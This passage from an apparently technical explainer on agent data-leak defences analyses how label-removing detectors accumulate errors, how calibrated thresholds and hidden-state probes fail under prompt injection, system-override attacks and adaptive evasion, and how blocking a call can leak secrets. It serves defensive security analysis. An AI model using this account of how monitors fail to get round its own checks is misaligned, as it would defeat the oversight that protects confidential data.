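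Errors also accumulate when software uses a signal to remove labels. Suppose the assistant summarizes the memo, uses the summary in a note, and continues like this for ten steps. At each step, the software has a 1% chance of wrongly removing the confidential label. Once the label is gone, later steps treat the data as public. The chance of losing the label by the tenth step is at most 10 × 1% = 10%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the same cases fail at every step, it could be as low as 1%.

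To keep the total below 1% however misses at different steps are related, the company needs a miss rate of 0.1% per step. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 independent groups of examples to support that rate, about as many as Xu and colleagues had for each calibration.

### When an attacker writes the next case

Calibration assumes that a new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past scores. This assumption fails when an attacker writes the new case to fall on the permitted side of a threshold the company has already set. The argument for the 1% rate then fails too, even if the company calibrated on a million past emails.

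Rahman and colleagues give a bound on the damage. If calibration data follow a distribution *P* and new data follow *Q*, a threshold set for an error rate α has an error rate of at most

α + TV(*P*, *Q*).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any event. With α = 1% and a distance of 0.3, the bound is 31%. For text unlike anything in the calibration data, the bound reaches 100%, which makes it useless. A company can't calculate the distance for an attack it has never seen.

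In one of their experiments, the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent read. A fixed threshold from the earlier attacks then let through harmful changes to 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack brought the rate below 0.1%, but the guarantee held only because the software allowed very little, blocking or changing 84% of harmless arguments. Their separate thresholds did stay within the limit when attackers chose the least detectable of several successful prompts.

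Hidden-state probes can also fail when conditions change. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to recognize incorrect tool calls using only runs without attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 without an attack, 0.702 under prompt injection and 0.731 when the attack was in a tool. Under a system override attack, it fell to 0.431, so the probe tended to rate incorrect calls as safer than correct ones. Three simple measures of the model's uncertainty scored between 0.730 and 0.758 on the same calls. The probe's performance on normal traffic did not show which attack would make it fail.

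None of these attacks targeted the probe itself. Attackers who do target probes have evaded them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements to Google's probes don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Adding restrictions and removing labels

A detector's errors matter much less if it can only add restrictions. If the software runs a call only when both the label rules and the detector allow it, a call that the label rules forbid stays blocked even if an attacker completely controls the detector's score.

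If the detector can instead clear a call that the labels would block, the software runs the calls in *L* ∪ *D*. The detector is then a declassifier, Štorek and colleagues' term for the component that makes the final decision in their system. Suppose the label rules would block 100 leaks. All 100 stay blocked if the detector can only add restrictions, but a detector that removes labels with a 1% miss rate would release one on average, or up to ten if each label had to survive ten steps. Nobody could state the number in advance if the attacker adapts.

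However, adding restrictions is not always safe, because blocking a call can reveal a secret. Suppose the assistant's plan, written before any model read the memo, includes a harmless email to the supplier. An isolated model then summarizes the memo for the finance director, and a probe on that model stops the whole run if the probe's score is high. Without the probe, the email would go out whatever the price in the memo. If the score is high only for prices above $40 million, the supplier can infer the price range from the missing email.

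This violates noninterference, but not the guarantee of FIDES, which doesn't cover what an observer learns from the choice of calls. To prevent it, the software has to apply labels to the detector too. A decision to block a call may depend only on data that everyone who could notice the block is allowed to read. An alarm about the memo could then stop the note to the finance director, but not the email to the supplier. The message telling the agent about the block needs the same label as the data that triggered the alarm, or the agent could pass the information on.

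If the whole context has one label and there are no exceptions, calls to the supplier meet this condition automatically, because the label rules already block those calls once the assistant has read the memo, and before then its hidden states contain nothing about the price.

Even under this condition, added restrictions can cause problems that a confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover. They can block thousands of harmless calls, some of which may be urgent, such as one that revokes a former employee's access. A company may also label its files less carefully because it trusts the detector.

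A system can remove a label without relying on the detector to be right. The label search does this by having the model write a new reply without the memo. If the software instead removes the label from the original reply based on the detector's result, the company accepts the detector's error rate and should authorize the removal as it would any other declassification. It might accept that risk for routine internal notes but not for a board memo.

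### Closed models and updates

All of this requires access to the model's hidden states. Google can run probes on Gemini because it operates the model, but its customers would have to rely on whatever scores or alarms Google chose to provide. When Chauhan and Revankar tested closed models, they had to drop the probe from their prototype and use only the parts that work on text.

The alternative is to use an open surrogate model. Xu and colleagues tested this with four open models, treating each in turn as closed. Across the twelve combinations, using a surrogate was on average 0.4 points less accurate, on a 100-point scale, than using the closed model's own internals. Individual results ranged from 4.2 points worse to 3.2 points better. But the largest model they treated as closed had 8 billion parameters. A much larger model may connect facts in ways that a small surrogate doesn't, and a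 secret could leak through those connections.

With a surrogate, GIF's theorem would no longer cover the model that sends the email. Conformal calibration works with any score, so it can still guarantee an average miss rate for the closed model, but only if the company calibrates on labelled examples of that model's own calls. Xu and colleagues set thresholds from the surrogates' own outputs, which avoids the labelling but gives no formal guarantee for the model the surrogate stands in for.

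Model updates cause a similar problem. A probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight, and retraining the model can change what those numbers represent. The company then has to retrain the probe, collect labelled calls from the new model and set a new threshold. Until then, it has only the old model's results. A surrogate stays the same when a provider updates its model, but the calls it reads may change, and the provider may not announce every update. Label rules outside the model need no recalibration, although the new model may complete more or fewer tasks under them.
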